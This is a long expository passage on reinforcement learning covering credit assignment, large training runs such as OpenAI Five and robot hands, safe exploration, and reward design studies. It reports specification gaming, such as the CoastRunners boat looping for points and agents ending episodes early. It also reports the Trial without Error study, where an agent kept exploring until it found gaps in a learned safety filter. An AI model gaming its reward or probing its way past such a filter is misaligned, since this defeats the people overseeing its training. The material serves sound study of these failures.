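RUDDER needs episodes that already contain the delayed reward, so it does not help an agent find that reward. Its LSTM takes extra time to train and performs poorly on very long sequences. In Atari, it processed chunks of 500 frames. Prediction errors can also create misleading intermediate rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes simpler successors. One spreads the return evenly over all steps and relies on many episodes to reveal which actions matter. Another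 learns a reward for each step by training the rewards of randomly sampled steps to account for the whole return.

### Hindsight and memory

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) introduces a method that estimates how likely it is that the agent took a particular action, given a state it later reached. The method divides this hindsight probability by the probability that the policy gave the action at the time, then multiplies the later reward by the ratio.

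If the robot picks each lift half the time and only one leads to the right door, then every run that reaches the door used that lift. The lift's hindsight probability is 1 and its ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. If the robot also flashes a red or green light at random before setting off, half the runs that reach the door began with a red flash, so the ratio for red is 0.5/0.5 = 1. A ratio of 1 removes the reward from that action's advantage, so the flash gets no credit, however close it came to the delivery. An eligibility trace cannot distinguish the flash from the choice of lift in this way.

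The later state has to contain the right amount of information. If the robot's state includes a log of every light it flashed, the colour can be read from the log, and the ratio becomes 2 for whichever colour the robot used. The method then reduces noise no more than an ordinary average of returns does.

The original tests used small, hand-built tasks, and the method has been harder to apply to deep networks. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists how to learn the hindsight probabilities from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also addresses the practical difficulty of estimating the ratio. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adapts the idea to language models.

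*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) presents temporal value transport, an algorithm that uses the agent's memory to link an action to a much later reward, skipping the steps in between. When the agent strongly recalls an earlier moment, the algorithm adds the agent's current value estimate to the reward at that moment. In one test, set in simulated rooms, an agent picks up a key, spends a while collecting apples for small rewards, and then needs the key to open a door. If the agent strongly recalls picking up the key when it reaches the door, the algorithm adds the value estimated at the door to the reward for picking up the key.

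The method assumes that an agent recalls a moment because it mattered, which won't be true until the memory has learned what to store. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also point out that the method is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies. The value it adds is an extra reward that is not potential-based, so an agent could in principle earn more by creating memorable moments.

### Dividing the journey in half

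Multi-step targets shorten the chain only by a fixed factor. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, replace the chain with a method that joins short journeys into longer ones. It applies to goal-reaching tasks, where the value of state g from state s is γᵈ if the shortest route takes d steps. A route through a halfway point w cannot be shorter than the best route, so

V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g),

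with equality if w lies on a shortest route. For example, two journeys of eight steps give 0.99⁸ × 0.99⁸ = 0.99¹⁶. Starting from single steps, the agent can double the length each time, so a journey of 1,024 steps takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024.

Searching all states for the best halfway point tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. Earlier methods of this kind failed completely on most of the simulated robot tasks. Transitive RL considers only halfway points that lie between the two states in the same recording. It also gives short journeys more weight in training, because the errors in two halves add up when they are joined. With datasets of up to a billion transitions, it often outperformed earlier methods on robot tasks longer than 1,000 steps.

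*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) explicitly trains value estimates for the parts of a journey before those for the whole. According to the paper, without reliable values for single steps, the estimates are based only on one another and collapse to zero.

The method's use of single steps also makes it fail when actions have random results. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teleporter that sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability, one of them a step from the goal and the other ten steps away. The method joins recorded steps into a two-step route, as if the agent could choose where to land, and computes a value of 0.980. The correct value is 0.938, which corresponds to about 6.4 steps. More data does not reduce this error. The method also learns nothing about pairs of states that never appear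 in the same recording.

Chowdhury and colleagues fix both problems by bringing back a one-step temporal-difference target. This target averages correctly over random results, and errors can't build up over a long chain because it spans only one step. Joining journeys lets the method handle long distances. The combined method had the highest average success rate on 19 simulated tasks, which included random, deterministic and stitching tasks, where the agent has to combine parts of different recordings.

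## Training records: simulated games, simulated hands and real robots

The lock and puzzle experiments vary one thing at a time. Large training runs are harder to interpret, because all the difficulties occur together and engineers respond to them together, but their records show what was enough to succeed. The best-known runs, from 2018 and 2019, all relied on simulators that could produce years of experience in a day. Later work on real robots shows what people have to supply without such a simulator.

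### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting the many games that its opponents abandoned. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training, which used a somewhat simplified version of the game. The program could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts chose which items to buy.

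A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program acted 7.5 times a second, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game. At each decision, a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions.

The program learned Dota 2 by playing against current and past versions of itself. According to OpenAI (2019), it played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months, or roughly 500 million games. A person who had played for 10,000 hours would have about 1/40,000 of that experience.

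Part of the 45,000 years of training went into developing the program. The team changed the network, the inputs and the rules more than twenty times during the run. A second run, which used the final design from the start, took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and the resulting program beat the original in over 98% of games. But a fifth of 45,000 years is still thousands of years, and the team needed the first run to find the final design.

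Berner and colleagues expressed the discount factor, γ, as a time horizon, using the rule-of-thumb 1/(1 − γ) steps multiplied by the 0.133 seconds between decisions. Over the first run they raised this horizon from 60 seconds to 840 by increasing γ from about 0.998 to 0.99984. This was far longer than usual. OpenAI noted that in an earlier version of the program a reward's weight halved after five minutes of delay, compared with 4.4 seconds for the longest setting in the Rainbow experiments.

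To test whether a longer horizon helped, the researchers took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued its training with longer ones. The agent improved with each increase up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains shrank. This is good evidence that a policy gradient can learn from rewards thousands of steps away if it has enough data. But even with the final horizon of 14 minutes, a win at the end of a 45-minute game had only about 4% of its full weight at the start, so the early game depended heavily on intermediate rewards.

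The run also used each piece of data only about once. In small-scale tests, using the data two or three times halved the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent. OpenAI could collect new data instead, because it had up to 172,800 processors playing the game. Other designs can reuse data much more heavily, as BBF does with eight updates per decision.

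### Twenty-one rewards

The team wanted the program to win, but it also rewarded 20 other things that experienced players consider good or bad. It wrote the list at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game and changed it little afterwards. Some of the entries were:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
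| Losing one's own hero | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

The team penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings gold and experience points, and they wanted to reduce the total reward.

Three adjustments followed. The program subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. It multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because late-game heroes are so powerful that their rewards would otherwise have dominated training. Finally, it mixed each hero's own reward ρᵢ with the team's average ρ̄:

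rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

The researchers called τ "team spirit" and raised it from 0.3 to 1. When τ is low, a hero's reward depends mostly on its own actions, which makes credit assignment easier early in training. Raising τ to 1 removes a hero's reason to take gold that a teammate could use better.

The list resembles potential-based shaping, but Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not apply. They also found a sign that the reward no longer closely tracked winning. While debugging, someone replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the modified program won about 55% of its games against the original. The shaped reward hardly changed, which may be why training had never found this improvement.

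In a small-scale experiment, the researchers removed the intermediate rewards and rewarded the program only for the result, with a horizon of one hour. The program learned much more slowly but still reached a skill rating of 155. A hand-written program that could beat beginners scored about 100, and the version that beat the champions scored 254. The program could therefore learn from the sparse reward, but nobody showed that it would have reached champion level that way.

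Self-play probably helped here. When two copies of the same program play each other, one of them wins, so there are successes to learn from at every level of skill. A random agent in a combination lock, by contrast, almost never receives a reward.

### AlphaStar's start from human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a sparse reward and a great deal of human data. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, without discounting, in games with thousands of actions. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that, before reinforcement learning, the program learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, it ranked above 99.8%.

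Training still took a great deal of play. In an earlier version, which beat a top professional 5–0, each agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years in 14 days, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019).

Human games also guided the reinforcement learning. Training penalized the program for moving too far from the imitation policy, and at times gave it extra reward for constructing buildings in the same order as a human player. In a simplified test, an agent with all this help reached a rating of 1,540, and one without any human data reached 149, on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0.

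Vinyals and colleagues explain the gap with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so it stops building them long before it learns to use them well. Random exploration is very unlikely to find the whole sequence of thousands of steps that such a strategy requires. The program learned from human games that such strategies existed. OpenAI Five used almost no recordings of people, but it needed people who could assign a value to a tower or a unit of gold.

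### A robot hand trained in simulation

A physical robot hand cannot practise for centuries. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation to turn a block to a series of target orientations. The reward at each step was the reduction in the angle to the target, so turning the block away lost as much reward as turning it back gained. The hand also received a reward of 5 for reaching a target and −20 for dropping the block.

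A policy trained in one simulator learns to rely on that simulator's properties, including its errors. If the simulated block has slightly too much friction, the policy may learn a grip that slips in reality. The researchers therefore used domain randomisation, training the policy across many versions of the simulator. They varied the block's size and weight, the friction, the strength of the motors and gravity. They also added sensor noise, delays and small random pushes.

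The policy had a memory, so it could adapt to the version it was in. After it had handled the block for five seconds, its internal state showed in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

With randomisation, the hand needed about 100 years of simulated practice to reach the performance it reached in about 3 years without it. On 6,144 processor cores, this took 50 hours instead of 1.5. The researchers then tried policies from different simulators on the real hand, ten times each, and counted successful rotations in a row, up to 50.

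| Training simulator | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All randomisations | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| Fixed physics | 2 |
| No delays, pushes or similar effects | 2 |
| No randomisations | 0 |

Almost all of the extra practice therefore went into coping with the simulator's errors, and without it the policy was useless on the real hand. Even with the best simulator, a large gap remained. The same policy achieved a median of 50 rotations in simulation, while its ten attempts on the real hand ranged from 1 to 50. Sometimes the block's edge caught in a screw hole that the simulator did not include.

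*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated the randomisation. Training began in a single version of the simulator, and the program widened the range of each property whenever the policy did well at the edge of the current range. Engineers didn't have to set the ranges manually, and the task stayed difficult as the policy improved. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months. The hand learned only to handle the cube, while a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The hand solved fully scrambled cubes in about 20% of attempts.

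### Simulators since then

The computing these records required has since become much cheaper. *Isaac Gym* (2021) describes a simulator that runs on graphics processors and uses it to reproduce the hand experiments. *DeXtreme* (2022) used the same simulator to train another robot hand, again entirely in simulation because learning on a real robot would need so many samples. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) trains hands with 16,384 parallel simulations on a single graphics processor, whereas the Rubik's cube project used 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 cores each.

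The newer projects still use many of the older methods. *DeXtreme* has a hand-weighted reward, with a bonus of 250 for reaching the target and penalties for large or jerky movements. It also needed a discount factor of 0.998 instead of 0.99 to train a policy with memory. *DexMimicAnything* learns from human demonstrations but still randomises friction and gradually introduces random forces during training.

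Faster simulation does not make the simulator more accurate. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between simulation and reality using the Atari game Breakout, which is easy to simulate exactly. In the physical set-up, a camera watches the game on a screen and the agent sends key presses from a second computer. Unlike in simulation, the game keeps running while the agent chooses an action, and each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, the average for human typists.

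They trained DQN for 10 million steps in three ways. The scores are human-normalised interquartile means.

| Training | Time | Score where it trained | Score in the physical set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.3 days | 11.6 | 0.02 |
| Camera images | 8.2 days | 0.65 | — |
| Full physical set-up | 19.1 days | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The agent trained in the simulator played more than eleven times as well as a person there, but barely better than random outside it. The rules of the game were the same, so the camera and the timing must account for the drop in performance. Similarly, the robot hand's median was zero without randomisation.

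Training in the physical set-up avoided the mismatch but took about 60 times as long, and the agent still learned far less from the same number of steps. Real machines may therefore need more samples than the counts published for simulators. The experiment covered only one game and one agent per set-up, so the gap could be much larger or smaller in other cases.

### Hours of practice on real robots

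Some robots have nevertheless learned useful skills in hours. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) found that simple tasks, such as opening a door or stacking Lego blocks, generally took 2 to 4 hours of practice. One robot learned to stack blocks in a little over two hours with a model-free method, and another learned a comparable task in about ten minutes by fitting simple models of its own movements.

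Laboratory conditions made these tasks easier. Many of the robots received exact positions instead of images. In one experiment, a robot learned to put a shape into a toy cube held in its other hand, so it could reset the task itself and always knew where the cube was. The skills usually worked only with the objects used in training, and broader skills took more practice. Zhou and colleagues cite a Google and Berkeley project in which seven robots made 580,000 real grasps to reach a 96% success rate.

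Ibarz and colleagues also point out that a robot, unlike a video-game agent, does not receive a score. If the robot learns from camera images, engineers may have to build a separate vision system to judge from those images whether it has succeeded.

World models can reduce the practice a robot needs even further. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) applied the Dreamer algorithm to four robots without a simulator or demonstrations. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in one hour. When the researchers began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up. Its hand-written reward gave credit for being upright, standing and moving forward, so the robot had useful feedback long before it could walk.

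Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) added human help, and learning was similarly fast on much more delicate work. Their system, HIL-SERL, learned tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer's motherboard, with near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. People first gave about 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task and labelled images of success and failure to train a detector, which then supplied the reward. During practice, a person watched the robot and took over the controls when it got into trouble. On average, the resulting policies succeeded about twice as often as policies trained by imitation and completed tasks 1.8 times as fast.

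More recent work starts from large models already trained on demonstrations of many tasks. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described RECAP, a method that improves such a model using its own attempts at folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. Operators correct the robot when it goes wrong, and people label whether each attempt succeeded. A value function then estimates which actions brought the robot closer to success, and the model learns to produce more of them. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

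The training times of an hour or two depend on human help. The demonstrations remove most of the search for a first success, the detector replaces a hand-written reward, and the corrections keep practice close to behaviour that works. These are sensible ways to make learning easier, but each requires a person who already knows how to do the task or can recognise success. The times therefore do not show that a robot can learn any task from scratch that quickly.

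### Mistakes during learning

A simulated hand that drops its block loses 20 points and starts again. Mistakes in the real world can have worse consequences. Broken hardware was one of the main difficulties for Andrychowicz and colleagues, and repairs often changed how their robot hand behaved. Zhou and colleagues give a more serious example. An agent that controls a power grid without knowing how long the circuit breakers take to respond could cause a short circuit and a fire.

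This safety problem would exist even with a perfect reward. An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. A delivery robot learns nothing from a large penalty for falling down the stairs until it has fallen, unless it can learn about stairs in some other way. Safe exploration is the study of how to avoid such mistakes while learning.

Constrained reinforcement learning separates harm from the reward. At each step the agent receives a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It must find the policy with the highest expected return whose expected total cost stays within a limit d:

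maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ during training while the average cost is above the limit d and lowering it while the average is below. The designer can then choose an acceptable number of collisions without guessing how many deliveries a collision is worth.

The guarantee covers only the average number of collisions. With d = 0.01 collisions per shift, a policy may still cause a collision in one shift out of every hundred. The guarantee also applies only to the policy that training is supposed to find. During training, the algorithm has to exceed the limit before it can learn when to raise the penalty.

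Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) built Safety Gym, a benchmark that counts the steps simulated robots spend in unsafe states while they reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The standard limit is 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Ordinary algorithms earned the most reward but went far over the limit. Versions with an adjustable penalty for unsafe steps came close to meeting the limit but earned much less reward.

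Training for the simpler robots lasted 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes. Even an agent that exactly met the limit in every episode would have spent 250,000 steps in unsafe states. If each of those steps were a collision with a person, nobody would run this training outside a simulator.

### Blocking catastrophes by hand

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent every catastrophe, including the first. A person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked any action that would lead to what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. After about four hours, a second network, trained on the person's decisions, took over the blocking.

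A blocking network prevented all of the simple catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders without hurting the agent's learning. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were harder to recognise, it reduced their number but did not eliminate them. The agent kept exploring until it found situations in which the network made mistakes. A filter that works in typical situations may therefore fail when the agent can earn more reward by getting past it.

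The human labour also grows quickly as catastrophes become rarer. If the blocking network needs n examples of dangerous actions, a fraction p of the agent's actions are dangerous, and a person needs t seconds to judge each action, the total is

t × n/p.

For example, if one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a person has to watch for about 28 hours to see 100 dangerous actions, at 0.1 seconds per action. If only one in a million is dangerous, it takes about 2,800 hours. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version of the method would need an infeasible amount of labour in more complex environments.

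### Ruling out rare failures

Testing a finished policy faces a similar limit. Suppose that a robot's failures occur independently at a constant rate of f per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−fT).

To rule out a rate above f with 95% confidence, an engineer needs enough failure-free hours to make this probability at most 5%. This gives

T = ln(20)/f ≈ 3/f.

For a failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, T is about 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 100 robots would need about four months. If one failure occurs during the test, T rises to about 474,000 hours.

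Most robot results come from tests that are far too short to support claims of this kind. Two hours without a failure rules out only failure rates above 1.5 per hour, and 100 successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

The calculation also assumes that the policy and its surroundings stay the same. If a robot keeps learning after the test, its policy differs from the one the engineer tested. The earlier test hours no longer support the same conclusion unless there is another reason to believe that an update cannot make the robot less safe.

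In 2018, the simulator for the robot hand produced about two years of experience per hour, so it could have supplied the 300,000 hours in less than a day. But tests in the simulator would have measured only the failures that it could produce. They would have missed the block catching in the screw hole, because the simulated hand had no screw holes.

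## Studies of reward writing: user experiments, audits and failure reports

Engineers wrote most of the rewards in these training runs by hand, including OpenAI Five's list of 21. The usual method is trial and error, in which the designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and adjusts the numbers. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

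### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to write a reward for a simple game called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

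A reward for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry expresses the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants used some form of shaping.

When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards were correct, meaning that the best policy under the reward also got the best possible score. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 were correct. The participants knew that the corners could change, so 16 of them (53%) failed to write a reward that expressed the task.

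One participant submitted these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

If the food is nine steps away, the best policy under this reward is never to eat, even though the ranking looks sensible. An agent that keeps drinking at the water earns 0.3 per step forever. On a good trip to the food, it earns 2.7 on the way there and about 10 while eating, until it becomes thirsty, then loses 9 on the way back. That totals about 3.7 over 28 steps, whereas drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4.

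The participant had rated each state separately, as 83% of the group did, but an agent maximises the sum of rewards. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward of 0.5 for that state. That reward function failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

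### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used. To test this, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards for the game and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, so knowing a reward's rank with one setting barely helped predict its rank with the other. One reward led to a total score of at most about 20,000 with the first setting and at least 87,000 with the second, out of a possible 400,000.

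The researchers also tested 107 rewards that participants had tried with each of four algorithms. The correlations between the rewards' scores under different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Chance probably explains some of the disagreement, because each score was an average of only ten runs, but the largest differences remained when the researchers did many more runs.

They also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 they could assess) overfitted their rewards. This figure is less convincing because it counts anyone who had earlier tried a reward that did better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The required margin was 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or just four steps per episode, and the test ignored the algorithm that the participant had chosen. People often discarded a better reward, but they had not necessarily tuned the final one to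 a particular algorithm.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and another to help the agent learn it. Researchers can then compare algorithms on the first, without favouring the algorithm they used to tune the second.

### An audit of driving rewards

Published rewards have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of the papers in depth, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. The table gives the results of six checks.

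| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include shaping, such as a bonus for staying in the middle of the lane? | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping |
| Does crashing halfway score lower than staying parked? | 7 of 9 rewards scored the crash higher |
| How often can a car crash before staying parked scores higher? | All 9 rewards allowed more crashes than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old causes |
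| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, but one racing car took poor lines because its reward favoured the centre of the track |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | All 8 teams that described their process did |
| Does the paper fully describe the task and reward? | 9 of 10 did not |

The other two checks are for outcomes that a reward leaves out or counts twice. Eight of the ten papers studied in depth used shaping, and none of them discussed whether it could change which policy is best.

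Many of these rewards give points for progress, so a car that crashes can score higher than one that stays parked. In one of them, as Knox and colleagues describe it, a car earns 1 for each metre and loses 0.00002 if a collision wrecks it. That penalty cancels only a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

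The crash-rate check is stricter. It asks how many successful trips per crash would make driving score the same as staying parked. One of the papers trained a car to cross an intersection with these rewards:

- −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds
- −10 for a collision
- +1 for reaching the other side

A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. Staying parked until the 20-second limit scores −1. If the car makes n successful crossings per crash, driving and parking score the same on average when

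(0.8n − 10.1)/(n + 1) = −1,

which gives n = 9.1/1.8, or about 5.1. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels about 110 metres per crash. Any car that crashes less often than this scores better by driving than by staying parked.

The strictest of the nine rewards set the limit at about one crash per kilometre, which Knox and colleagues roughly estimate to be 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk teenagers. To lower the limit to the teenagers' rate at the intersection, the designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

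Such a penalty would be hard to learn from. An agent early in training that crashed on one crossing in ten would lose an average of 18,000 per crossing and would soon learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

The audit covered research projects, one of them set in a racing game where crashes matter less, so it does not show that anyone put a dangerous car on the road. Knox and colleagues also had to estimate speeds and distances, and they left out discounting. But the gaps are far too large for these assumptions to explain.

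Designers can make the same kind of comparison for any task. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a person to rank examples of behaviour in pairs and then check how many pairs the reward ranks the same way. If there are no ties, their measure is

(agreements − disagreements)/(number of pairs),

so it runs from −1 to 1. If a reward agrees with the person on two pairs out of three, it scores 1/3. Potential-based shaping does not change the result.

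They tested the measure with 11 practitioners, again using Hungry Thirsty. Participants were 41% more successful at choosing rewards that led to good policies when they could see the measure than when they saw only the rewards. This is promising, but the study was small, and the measure can reveal a fault only if someone thinks to include an example of it.

### Three failures and their repairs

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure. OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and used the game's score as the reward. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress or finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than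 human players.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. The reward for the bicycle that rode in circles had the same fault. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or training on many racing games to infer their usual goal, but did not report testing any of these. Rewarding each target only once per lap would remove this loop, though it might leave others.

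The block-stacking arm is more instructive, because Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, also report what worked. The arm flipped the brick because they had measured the brick's height at the wrong point. They describe two other failures. In one, the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the reward for holding the brick before earning the reward for stacking.

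In the final version, the arm received 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm, which it could do only by holding it, and 1 for completing the stack. Further rewards rose smoothly as the hand approached the brick and as the held brick approached the stack. Popov and colleagues tested how much of this was necessary:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Completed stack only | Learned nothing |
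| Plus grasping | Learned to grasp, very slowly |
| Plus reaching | Learned to grasp faster, but not to stack |
| All terms, including the smooth ones | Learned the whole task |

They also avoided shaping by starting each attempt at a random point along the route of a controller that could already stack. Some attempts therefore started close to success, and the reward for a completed stack was enough. The arm learned the task in 1 million steps, compared with up to 10 million with shaping. The drawback is that this method requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task.

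In the third failure, an agent learned to end its episodes early. The evidence is weaker because Irpan heard about it from a colleague, who was training an agent to navigate a room. The agent received many penalties and seldom earned a positive reward. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent learned to leave as quickly as possible.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and an episode lasts up to 200 steps. An agent that never finds the goal loses 20 if it wanders until the episode ends, but only 0.5 if it leaves after five steps. Irpan does not say how his colleague fixed the problem, but in this example a penalty of 20 for leaving would be enough to make leaving worse than wandering.

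The same fault occurs in imitation learning, where an algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations. *DERAIL* includes two test tasks for it, which are identical except that every step earns a reward of 1 in the first and −1 in the second. An agent that always ends episodes early does badly in the first task but well in the second, so a benchmark containing only the second would not reveal the fault. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) discusses a fix in which the algorithm learns a separate reward for the end of an episode. This can still fail if an episode can end in several ways, because the agent may not learn to distinguish a good ending from a bad one.

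### How common are these failures?

Such stories cannot show how often rewards fail, because nobody recorded how many rewards worked. People are more likely to write about a striking failure, such as a boat catching fire, than about an agent that did what they wanted. They may also miss subtle failures, such as a car that drives slightly worse because its reward favours the middle of the lane. To estimate the failure rate, researchers have to choose a set of tasks in advance and count every result.

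Irpan thought that reward hacking was "the exception", and that agents much more often got stuck in a poor local optimum, a behaviour that small changes do not improve. This is an experienced researcher's impression, and he gave no counts to support it. In one of his examples, a simulated two-legged robot was rewarded for moving forward and learned to do so on its back. He guessed that it first discovered that falling forward was better than standing still, then learned to do a backflip, and then found it easier to slide along than to get up and run.

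A faulty reward and poor exploration can look alike on video, but they need different repairs. Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the return from the strange behaviour with the return from a similar attempt without it. If the strange behaviour earns more, the reward is wrong. If it earns less, the reward may be fine, and the agent needs better exploration or a better starting point.

### Rewards written by language models

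Language models can take over much of the trial and error. Eureka, a system from NVIDIA, gives a language model a description of the task and the simulator's source code. It then repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several rewards as computer code.
2. The system trains an agent on each reward.
3. It keeps the reward whose agent scores best.
4. The model reads a summary of the training and revises that reward.

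Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026). Text2Reward, a related system that also uses human feedback, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks. These results are impressive, although the experiments with Hungry Thirsty suggest that expert rewards are not very hard to beat.

This saves the designer's time but does not reduce the practice agents need. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that Eureka needs many full training runs. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), the model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and each agent trained for a million steps. The best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did, so the model could not reliably write a good reward without testing it. Because Eureka picks rewards by training agents with one algorithm,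 it may also overfit to that algorithm, as human designers do.

The same paper introduces a benchmark called BIRD and uses it to compare six systems of this kind under equal conditions. REvolve did best overall, but most of the others performed similarly. Further rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the models mainly adjusted the weights of existing terms. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped, including keeping the best version of an agent from any point in its training. They combined several simple choices into two new systems, which ranked first and second.

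*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) identifies another weakness in most of these systems, which is that they show the model how training went but not which part of the reward caused a failure. The paper's own system gives the model measurements of which actions the reward favours.

A more basic limitation is that Eureka needs a reliable score to pick the best agent, so someone must already have found a way to measure success. BIRD shows what can happen when such a score is wrong. Of 67 agents trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the available score, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well, so the fault was in the benchmark's own human-written reward.

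Another agent scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The study had only two raters, both researchers on the project, but identifying these failures does not require fine judgement.

### Rewards learned from people

Where no reliable score exists, people can judge the behaviour directly. In the usual method, a person watches two short clips and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a reward that accounts for these choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, the standard model is

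P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

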